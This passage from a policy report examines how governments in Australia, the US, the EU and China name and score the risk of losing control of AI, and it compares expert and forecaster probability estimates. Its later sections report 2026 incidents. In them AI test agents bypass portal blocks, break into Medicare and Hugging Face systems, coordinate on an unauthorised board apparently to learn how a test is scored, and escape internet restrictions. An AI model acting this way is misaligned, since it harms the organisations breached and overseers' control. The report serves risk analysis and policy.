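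The Australian panel was not especially alarmist compared with the experts in a larger study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. According to MIT Sloan, they judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to become catastrophic without mitigation, with "catastrophic" meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. But AI specialists made up the Delphi panel and much of the Australian one, so the two could share the same bias.

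### The government's response

No minister or department is known to have commented on the scores. The government announced an AI Safety Institute when it released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, as the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025) notes. It also dropped the mandatory rules for high-risk AI it had proposed earlier, according to the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'*.

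Good Ancestors had listed an institute first and an AI Act second in its recommendations to Home Affairs, and it got the institute but not the Act. The survey may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that campaigners had demanded an institute during the 2025 election. In *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, Sadler complained that Australia was the only signatory yet to keep its international commitments.

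The Productivity Commission's argument against an AI Act did not depend on how likely loss of control was. The Commission held that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort", because badly designed rules could slow innovation and existing privacy, consumer and discrimination law could cover much of what was needed. University of Queensland (2026) explains this view and criticises it. Some legal scholars agreed with the government. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed an approach based on finding gaps in existing regulation.

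In May 2026 the new institute agreed with its British counterpart to track developments in frontier AI, including its use in cyberattacks (ADS, *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*, 2026). Its first publication covers what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact (GovTech Review, *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, 2026).

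The survey notes that Australia has no national risk assessment of its own, so even a minister who accepted the survey's score would have had nowhere to record it. In *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Grundy and Sadler argue that the officials who convene infrastructure operators in an emergency have relationships with the wrong companies, because the law on critical infrastructure does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk. They warn that the government could face an AI incident with "no clear authority to respond". No Australian crisis plan is known to have named loss of control since they wrote.

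### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the blocks and opened non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar (*'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, 2026). OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence that it accessed patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

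The breach closely resembles Good Ancestors' example of an unauthorised action, in which an agent does market research by breaking into databases. It was at most a partial loss of control, and it does not support the experts' forecast of moderate harm. Nobody died, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The incident shows that agents do exceed their authority in the way the survey described, but also that an estimate of how often this happens should not be treated as an estimate of serious harm.

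The intrusion supports the experts' low opinion of existing safeguards more directly. The government's systems did not detect it. OpenAI found it on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public mailbox normally used for reporting security flaws. The agency that runs the portal took another five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency. If the agent had been copying itself to other networks, it would have had almost three months to spread before OpenAI reported it.

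Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he had already expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that he promised investigators would examine why the government had missed the intrusion. The government began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce to review how it handles cyber incidents involving AI. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the taskforce will also consider whether anyone broke the law and whether the law is suited to capable AI.

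A minor incident thus led to an official review within days, while a survey's warning of more than 1,000 deaths had not led to one in a year. It was announced as a review of cyber incidents, so it may well help companies report breaches faster and to the right officials in Canberra. The government has not announced plans to assess the likelihood of losing control of an AI system, or to create a national register that would include that assessment.

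## The United States, the European Union and China: the risk named in law and policy

The Australian experts scored loss of control although no government had asked them to. Officials in the United States, the European Union and China have instead named it, or a category that includes it, in laws, codes and plans without rating its likelihood. This spares them from entering "low" when they mean "we do not know". But a score helps governments rank a danger against others, and without one the response depends on what each document requires.

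| Document | What it triggers | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (US, 2022) | A study every ten years, and a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe | Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (EU, 2025) | A risk assessment of each of the most capable models | Companies that sign |
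| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (China, 2025) | Recommended safeguards | Developers and users of AI, without penalties |
| National emergency response plan (China, revised 2025) | Emergency planning | Central and local authorities |

### What Congress asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

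The Act's list of threats includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change, but not AI. Its last item is "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", which Homeland Security and FEMA took to mean AI when they commissioned the assessment. A summary by AEI, an American think tank, lists AI among the six areas Congress had requested. AI is in the assessment because officials read the law that way, and their successors could choose another technology. The phrase "intentional or accidental" has one advantage over the British and Canadian categories, because it covers a system that resists shutdown without anyone having to classify it as an accident or an attack.

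The Secretary of Homeland Security had a year to send Congress a report, and must send another every ten years. Each report must give expert estimates of the combined risk from all such threats over the next 30 years, estimating likelihood and consequences separately. It must also estimate both for each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible". It must list all potential threats, including any that "may have very low likelihood". A threat therefore has to be listed even if its probability is low or cannot be credibly estimated. In Britain, by contrast, officials discard "highly unlikely" versions of a risk before they score it.

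Ten years is a very long time between reports on AI, though it is reasonable for volcanoes, where the risk changes little over a decade. The second report is due by statute in December 2033, eleven years after the Act. The Secretary could revise the assessment of AI sooner, but the Act does not require it.

The Act also requires Homeland Security to add an annex to the federal government's emergency plans, setting out a strategy for meeting the basic needs of civilians in a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that several layers of critical infrastructure are down, state and local governments are largely inoperable, and the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions apply whatever the cause. A planner who prepared properly for such a catastrophe would also be prepared for many of the consequences of an AI system that disabled power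 and communications, though not for one that interfered with the repairs.

The Act's weak point is its timetable, which sets no deadline for adding the annex. FEMA must hold an exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex being added, and Homeland Security must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Both deadlines depend on the annex, so they may never take effect. No annex or exercise under the Act is publicly known.

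Congress also passed a weaker coordinating arrangement than the bill's sponsors had proposed. *Senate Report 117-254* describes an interagency committee that would have judged, for each risk, whether the government's plans to keep functioning were adequate. The final Act omits this committee and directs the Secretary and the head of FEMA to coordinate with officials from other departments. It gives the Secretary no new authority beyond that.

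### Six hazards, and numbers for some of them

Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified literature on the six hazards and considers deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of societies and the loss of human capabilities, such as health and control over one's surroundings. This last category is useful for assessing loss of control, because people could lose control over their society without many of them dying. The findings do not necessarily represent Homeland Security's opinion.

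What they could state about likelihood varied enormously:

| Hazard | Likelihood according to Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Supervolcano eruption | About once in 15,000 years |
| Asteroid about 300 metres across, enough to devastate a country | About once in 100,000 years |
| Asteroid about 3 kilometres across, enough for global devastation | About once in 10 million years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% |
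| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates run from negligible to over 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure, but natural pandemics will become more common |
| Catastrophe enabled by AI | "Deeply uncertain" |

The rarest events have the best-supported probability estimates. Geologists can defend an estimate of about 0.2 per cent for the chance of a supervolcano erupting in the next 30 years because they have found traces of 47 past eruptions of this size. No estimate for nuclear war has similar support, although hardly anyone would consider it less of a worry than a volcano. Officials who required a well-supported probability before preparing for a risk would therefore start with volcanoes and asteroids.

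Willis and colleagues call the AI risk deeply uncertain, in the technical sense that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes are related, what probabilities to assign, or how to value the outcomes. A bookmaker who is unsure of the odds in a horse race faces less uncertainty, because everyone agrees on which horses are running and what counts as winning.

They do not centre the assessment on probabilities because the evidence is too thin for several of the hazards, and they doubt that asking experts would help much with very new or poorly understood ones. The hazards also arise so differently that ranking them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they describe how each catastrophe could unfold, which parts of the process scientists understand, and where people could intervene. This is close to the scenario method the Canadians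 used in Ottawa, but applied to six hazards in a common format.

Willis and colleagues warn in a footnote that "low confidence is not a proxy for low probability." Low confidence means that the present understanding of a process could easily change. They were discussing how catastrophes lead to the collapse of civilisation, but the point applies equally to the loss of control, and every compiler of a risk register could usefully copy the warning.

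Their caution is open to a reasonable objection, because Congress had asked for expert estimates of the combined risk and made no exception for cases where an estimate was not feasible. A combined estimate is not among the tasks that Willis and colleagues list. The Australian survey shows that experts will answer such questions, and a wide range of answers would have shown Congress how much they disagreed. Anyone who allocates money between pandemics and AI must also act as if the two had some relative likelihood, even if no document states it. Willis and colleagues could reply that a published number soon loses its caveats, as the Canadian workshop's assumptions did. That concern is fair, but it is an argument for publishing ranges carefully.

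### AI as an amplifier, and as a danger of its own

Most of the AI chapter is about how AI could worsen other dangers. Terrorists could use it to design a pathogen, and a military could rely on it too heavily in a nuclear crisis. Willis and colleagues compare this to "pouring gas on a fire" and point out that AI, unlike an asteroid, has no physical effect by itself. Many of these cases involve misuse of AI, not loss of control.

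Willis and colleagues discuss partial, recoverable loss of control without calling it that, under the heading of disruption to economic and other systems. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of a fault in its new trading software. Willis and colleagues imagine AI causing similar errors across a stock market so quickly that people cannot correct them before the losses are large.

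They discuss the irreversible kind as "global human disempowerment". They write that its likelihood over a hundred years or so is unknowable, but that there is "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30. They consider it unclear how a catastrophe would follow even if people did lose control of a highly capable system, and they describe the existing scenarios as thought exercises.

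This is the nearest thing to a low-likelihood judgement in the assessment, but its footnote gives it limited support. The footnote cites two works, one on whether AI could be conscious and the other on whether large language models' apparent sudden gains in ability are real. The first is less relevant, because a system does not need to be conscious to resist being switched off. The second matters more because gradual progress would give people more warning, but abilities that grow gradually can still become dangerous within 30 years.

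The wording is also ambiguous, because "no compelling evidence" could mean either that the estimated risk is low or that there is no estimate. Elsewhere Willis and colleagues write that little empirical evidence exists about either the likelihood or the consequences of AI risk, which favours the second reading. A minister who saw only the sentence about 30 years would probably conclude that the estimated risk is low.

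On the same page, they report several surveys that fit poorly with it. In 2022, 559 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. An identical survey in 2016 also gave 5 per cent, and a similar one in 2019 gave 2 per cent. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. Taken at face value, that is about 25 times the chance of a supervolcano erupting within 30 years.

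The survey result should not be taken entirely at face value. Many of the 80 respondents had a background in studying existential risk, so they may have been more worried than most, and a catastrophe caused by AI need not involve a loss of control. Willis and colleagues treat the surveys as evidence of what the AI community thinks and as a reason for more research. They would have been more consistent if they had also treated the 30-year judgement as an opinion, since it rests on no better evidence.

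They also don't settle exactly how the risk is changing. In one table they list the trend for AI over the next decade as "increasing", but they write beside it that the uncertainties are too large to determine any change with confidence. They seem to be fairly sure of the direction of the change but not its size.

### A strategy without a recovery plan

Willis and colleagues looked for ways to make each catastrophe less likely, interrupt it, soften its effects and recover afterwards. For AI, they list developing trustworthy systems, possibly pausing until safety protocols exist, having humans oversee high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release, and keeping the ability to modify a system or return it to an earlier version. Under response and recovery they write "not applicable", because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

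AI is the only one of the six hazards to get this answer. For supervolcanoes, they at least mention untested ideas, such as catching erupted material with stratospheric tents. It is odd to count that as an option but leave out keeping paper records in hospitals.

The entry is defensible for a permanent loss of control, but it makes little sense for a recoverable incident like Apollo Research's hospital lockout. A hospital can plan for a lockout without knowing which model will fail or why, and the assumptions that Congress wrote into the Act work the same way. Willis and colleagues themselves recommend combining measures that help with many catastrophes, such as civil defence and stronger government capacity, which would presumably help after an AI catastrophe too.

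One of their recommendations is to develop plans and strategies once an assessment is "supported with adequate evidence". This protects taxpayers from expensive preparations for imaginary dangers. For AI, though, adequate evidence may come only after a serious incident. Another recommendation, that governments adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove, partly addresses this problem. The suggested method is to test a set of measures against many scenarios and keep those that work tolerably well in most of them, rather than look for the best response to the most likely future.

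An exercise on AI would be a departure for FEMA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises*, the 2016 national exercise covered terrorism, the 2018 exercise a hurricane and the 2022 exercise an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest. The 2020 exercise was meant to cover cybersecurity, but FEMA cancelled most of it because its staff were busy with COVID-19. All four exercises preceded the Act.

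American policy has since moved towards ranking risks. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the country's preparedness policies and a new National Risk Register. MeriTalk's *Trump National Resilience Strategy Pushing Risk Management to States* describes a change from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) followed in June. Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026) describes a change from preparing for every possible threat to spending on those the government considers most significant.

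The change from an all-hazards policy to a risk-informed one could easily weaken preparation for a danger like loss of control. Under an all-hazards policy, a city buys generators because it may lose power, whatever the cause. A risk-informed policy directs money to the risks that rank highest, so officials first have to rank them, and RAND's researchers had declined to do that for AI. The lack of a likelihood estimate therefore matters more under the new approach, although there is a good case for that approach, since no government can prepare equally for everything.

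US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that did not. It explicitly names loss of control and defines it broadly enough to include a system that acts outside the limits its operators set. Congress is not known to have passed the bill.

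### The European Union: a duty on companies

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they are doing so by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

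The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The drafters put it on the list of risks for every signatory and every model the chapter covers, and a company cannot remove it by deciding that it is improbable. Work on the risk can therefore start before anyone agrees on how probable it is.

The company first gathers evidence, tests the model, and works out how the model could cause the harm. It then estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be, compares the result with limits it has set in advance, and decides whether it can go ahead. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The Code also accepts a risk matrix, so a company could place loss of control in the same kind of grid that the British use, but only after testing the model.

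The question is also narrower than the one in a national register, because a company estimates the risk from its own model, while a government needs to know the risk from all of them. If 20 models each had a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a serious incident, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one incident would be about 10 per cent. Every company could truthfully report a low risk while the public faced a considerable one. Somebody has to combine the reports, and the Code does not assign that task to the companies.

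Signatories must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within fixed periods. They have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own parameters to another computer. OpenAI, which signed the Code, told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion 30 days after discovering it. The Code did not apply there, and a company might have argued that the breach was not serious, but the comparison gives some idea of how much sooner a deadline could require a report.

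The Code's weaknesses are fairly clear. Companies assess their own models and set their own limits. Meta refused to sign, though it must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate this in some other way. Under the Act as passed, the Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, a year after their duties began. The Code applies to developers, so it does nothing to prepare hospitals or electricity companies for an incident.

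That last gap falls under a different policy, the Commission's preparedness strategy of March 2025, which promised an EU-wide assessment of risks and threats, including natural disasters and hostile acts. The assessment could connect the company reports to civil protection, for instance by identifying which member states could disconnect a data centre at night. But if it ranks risks in the usual way, the Commission will face the question that the Code avoided.

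### China: a described danger and an emergency plan

China's main official description of the danger is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which its cybersecurity standards committee and partners released in September 2025. The framework considers a possible sudden loss of control, in which an AI system makes an unexpected leap in intelligence, obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with people for control. This scenario is more dramatic than Bengio and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require self-awareness, and closer to the Rogue ASI scenario from Ottawa.

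The new version includes a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and it recommends that operators be able to halt a system in an emergency. It also suggests grading AI risks by the setting in which a system is used, how intelligent it is, and how widely it is used. Officials can observe all three today, whereas the probability of an unprecedented event is a matter of judgement. These grades can help officials decide how closely to supervise a system, but not whether to spend more on AI risks than on earthquakes.

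The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. China's national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, has more force within the government and includes AI security incidents among the emergencies officials should prepare for. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase can cover a hacked system as well as an uncontrollable one. Translating it only as "safety" may make the plan seem more focused on loss of control than was intended.

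The plan is an umbrella document, and its practical effect depends on the more detailed plans that ministries and provinces write under it. An entry in it establishes that somebody is responsible for AI incidents, but does not show that a provincial official knows which data centre to disconnect or has ever rehearsed giving the order.

### Whether naming a danger changes anything

A sceptic would argue that a government can name a danger instead of doing something harder about it. The American case supports this rather well. Supporters of the 2022 Act wanted more than a description of the risk. In an opinion article for Breaking Defense (2022), former national security officials called on the federal government to "assess and develop practical mitigation steps". The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* urged lawmakers to think about what should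 follow an assessment. The assessment became public after the Act's deadline had passed, but no annex or exercise is publicly known.

The case isn't conclusive, because officials may have written an annex and kept it private. The delay is also weak evidence that anyone dismissed AI in particular, since the other five hazards were in the same position. It more strongly suggests that a law without a deadline or new authority does little about any catastrophe.

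It is also uncertain how well the stronger measures work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts on the most promising ways to make AI catastrophes less likely, and reported that the effectiveness of the various legal and policy measures remained uncertain. A company required to assess loss of control can fill in the documents conscientiously while its tests miss the behaviour that matters.

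However, even the American study had effects that listing the risk on a matrix might not have had. It made the government's reasoning public, so anyone can see that a judgement about 30 years rests on a footnote about consciousness and emergent abilities, and can ask for better reasoning. Nobody outside the British government can examine the science department's loss-of-control scenarios in this way. The wording has also changed since 2024, when RAND's researchers described AI takeover as largely a subject for philosophers. Romanosky and colleagues list loss of human control beside cyberattacks and biological weapons among the harms that cause growing concern. The two groups of researchers were different and were answering different questions, so the change may reflect two years of progress in AI more than anything Congress did.

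The European Code provides the clearest evidence that naming loss of control as a risk can matter, because it attaches a task, a deadline and, through the AI Act, a possible fine. A signatory that left loss of control out of its assessment would be breaking a specific commitment, which the AI Office could identify. An American official who left it out of the next ten-year report would only have to explain why AI was no longer an emerging technology of concern.

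## Where the low likelihood comes from

Calling loss of control a wildcard implies that it is unlikely, whereas a law can name it without stating how likely it is. Officials who call it unlikely mostly rely on expert opinion or on the absence of past cases. Both are evidence, but many of the experts were asked about human extinction, which is a different event. The absence of past cases became a weaker argument in 2026, when AI agents broke into several real organisations.

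### What the official reviews report

*Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a paper from the UK Government Office for Science, reported that many experts considered existential risk from AI to have "very low likelihood and few plausible routes". It gave no figure or time period. It also said that there was too little evidence to rule the danger out, that the debate was unlikely to end soon, and that there were no agreed tests for the characteristics that would make a system dangerous. Officials therefore have several reasons not to use "very low likelihood" as a likelihood score, even though it sounds like one.

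The phrase also referred to existential risk, not to loss of control. *UK Government publishes Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks* quotes another British government paper from 2023, which dealt with AI systems that reduce human control. That paper reported that many experts thought the likelihood was very low, while many others thought losing control was a real possibility. Civil servants could cite this passage to support either a low or a high score.

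Later reviews emphasise that experts disagree. The House of Lords Library writes that they differ on when, "if ever", AI systems that actively undermine control will become a significant risk. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly" because experts have different expectations of what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

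Evidence on capabilities published in February 2026 supported the sceptics. AI agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The evidence on behaviour was less clear. Models had misbehaved in experiments, but nobody knew whether this was a sign of anything worse to come. The risk also depends on where people use AI. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, so a company can change the risk by changing what a model can access, even if the model stays the same.

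The evidence on capabilities has gone out of date fastest. Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019, which is roughly a threefold increase each year. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and AISI later estimated a little over four months. Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase each year. Anyone whose low estimate depended on agents being unable to work alone for long should at least recheck it.

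### What the forecasters were asked

The most cited probabilities come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, roughly half of the 169 participants were experts on dangers such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

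The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

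The median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, figures that Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* also reports. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12 per cent and 2.13 per cent. After four months of paid argument, the experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

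Neither group is obviously more likely to be right. People who choose a career studying AI risk probably worried about it beforehand. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a record of accurate predictions about the year 2100. Longterm Wiki reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI won gold in July 2025. Events that a careful forecaster gives a 2.3 per cent chance still happen about once in 43 times, so a single miss proves little. But it does suggest that the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and their low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI may partly reflect that expectation.

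AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish on machine learning, has asked a question much closer to loss of control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the project's survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent.

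The two answers are inconsistent, because humanity being disempowered by uncontrollable AI is one way of being disempowered by AI, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning control seems to have doubled the estimate, perhaps because it gave respondents a specific story to imagine. An official who used either figure would be relying partly on how the question was worded.

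The estimates therefore refer to quite different events:

| Event | Who estimated it | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
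| AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Inability to control AI causes the same outcome, at any time | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |
| Loss of control causes at least moderate harm in Australia within five years | Experts surveyed by Good Ancestors, 2025 | 10–20% |

Only the questions in the last two rows are about control. An estimate of extinction can't replace them because it leaves out incidents from which people recover, as well as permanent ones that, as Gruetzemacher notes, could leave people alive but marginalised indefinitely. It may also include cases in which a person was in control throughout, since some forecasters would attribute an extinction to AI if a terrorist had used AI to design the pathogen that caused it. The probability of loss of control could therefore be higher or lower than the 3 per cent estimated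 for extinction.

### Turning a century into five years

British risk owners need the chance of an event within five years, while the tournament's questions covered the period to 2100. To convert a forecast to 2100 into a five-year probability, an official has to assume how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is that it is the same every year, in which case a probability of *p* over *n* years becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^(5/*n*) over five years.

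Spread evenly over the 78 years between the tournament's close and 2100, the AI experts' 3 per cent becomes about 0.195 per cent over five years. That puts extinction by AI just inside Britain's lowest likelihood band, which ends at 0.2 per cent. But if the experts expected the whole risk to fall within the first 20 years, after which people would either have solved the problem or died out, the five-year figure rises to about 0.76 per cent, one band higher. The ten-year figure would be 1.5 per cent, two bands higher.

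| Estimate for 2100 | Five-year chance if spread over 78 years | British score | Five-year chance if spread over 20 years | British score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, experts (3%) | 0.195% | 1 | 0.76% | 2 |
| Extinction, superforecasters (0.38%) | 0.024% | 1 | 0.095% | 1 |
| Catastrophe, experts (12%) | 0.82% | 2 | 3.1% | 3 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (2.13%) | 0.14% | 1 | 0.54% | 2 |

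In three of the four rows, the score depends on the assumed timing. The exception is the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, which stays in the lowest band unless the whole risk falls within about nine and a half years. For the experts' estimate, even the starting date matters. Even if nothing about AI had changed, an official who still believed the 3 per cent estimate in late 2026 and spread it over the remaining 74 years would get 0.206 per cent and a score of 2.

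An even spread is probably wrong, because the most severe scenarios need AI systems that do not exist yet. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. That implies very roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and another 40 per cent between 2050 and 2100.

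If a permanent loss of control requires such systems, these experts should give it a very low probability for the next five years and a higher one for the 2040s. Spreading the 3 per cent evenly over 2050 to 2100, for example, gives almost nothing today and about 0.3 per cent in each five-year period after 2050. A register compiled in 2026 would then be right to put the risk in the lowest band, even if preparations had to start early. The institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, so the 2050 date may well be too late.

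Officials should not copy any of these converted numbers into a register, but the conversions do show that a "lowest band" rating establishes little. An official can start with a median estimate of 3 per cent for human extinction, which most people would consider alarming, and reach the lowest band by spreading the risk over enough years.

### Unlikely, or unknown

Some researchers argue that an event without a base rate should have no likelihood score. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that the lack of relevant historical data hinders measurement of loss of control. Analysts can ask experts instead, but researchers have hardly studied how well that works for advanced AI. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, above all when people use them to compare risks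 from different fields or to allocate resources, which are the two main uses of a national register.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of laboratory evidence, supports the same position. It examines studies of the properties that a dangerous system would need, and checks whether each test measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced a result that would hold outside the laboratory. It finds that current and near-term models may have some of these properties, but that the evidence makes loss of control only weakly plausible. According to the review, this finding reflects "the immaturity of evaluation science" and does not mean that the risk is low. A hurried compiler could easily misread "weak plausibility" as grounds for a likelihood score of 1.

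The lack of precedent is an especially poor guide to how likely extinction is. People would find no past human extinction in the records even if extinction were likely, because nobody would be left to look. The absence of earlier cases does count as evidence against a loss of control that leaves people alive, but that evidence covers only the few years in which capable agents have existed.

The counterargument is that the probability of any unprecedented disaster can be called unknown. Nobody has a base rate for an alien invasion either, but that is no reason for a treasury to budget for one. Most disasters that people imagine never happen, so officials need some way to dismiss them, and the lack of precedent is a reasonable place to start.

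Sceptics can also point to the number of things that would have to go wrong. In the 2023 paper, the UK government set out what an existential catastrophe would require. A model would have to gain control of weapons, financial networks or something equally consequential, either because people gave it control or because it took control itself. It would also need the skill to manipulate those systems and to defeat human countermeasures. A long series of steps can be improbable even if each step is fairly likely. For example, ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each have a combined chance of about 11 per cent.

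That calculation tends to produce figures that are too low, for two reasons. The first is that it treats related steps as independent. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being able to seize control of a financial network and a 10 per cent chance of being able to evade shutdown. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1 per cent. But the skills overlap, and if a system that could seize the network had an 80 per cent chance of being able to evade shutdown, the chance of both would be 8 per cent.

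The other reason is that several chains of events may lead to loss of control. The UK government described three. A system could pursue a harmful goal and avoid correction. One company's model could end up running many key systems and then fail. People could also become irreversibly dependent on systems they do not understand. If the three were independent and each had a 2 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 6 per cent. So an argument that loss of control is unlikely because it requires many conditions has to cover every chain, including those in which no system resists correction.

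On balance, the sceptics are right that officials can defend a low figure for permanent loss of control, provided they write down the conditions for it and their reasons for doubting each one. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they trace the events that could lead from a failed pump to a release of radiation. Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to adapt such methods to AI, including one applied to nine models of cyber risk.

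But the fact that it has never happened does not by itself justify a low score, and a single score records expert disagreement poorly. The tournament's estimates of human extinction from AI alone range about thirtyfold, from 0.024 per cent to 0.76 per cent over five years, depending on the group and the timing. The British format could show this as a line across two bands. An official who entered that range would acknowledge uncertainty without treating all probabilities as equally credible.

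### The agents that broke into real organisations

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers were probably agents it had been running in a test of their hacking abilities, and it moved to contain them.

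On 26 August, METR published a report on its investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

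There were other cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), malicious software released by one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal in June. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then stopped the training run.

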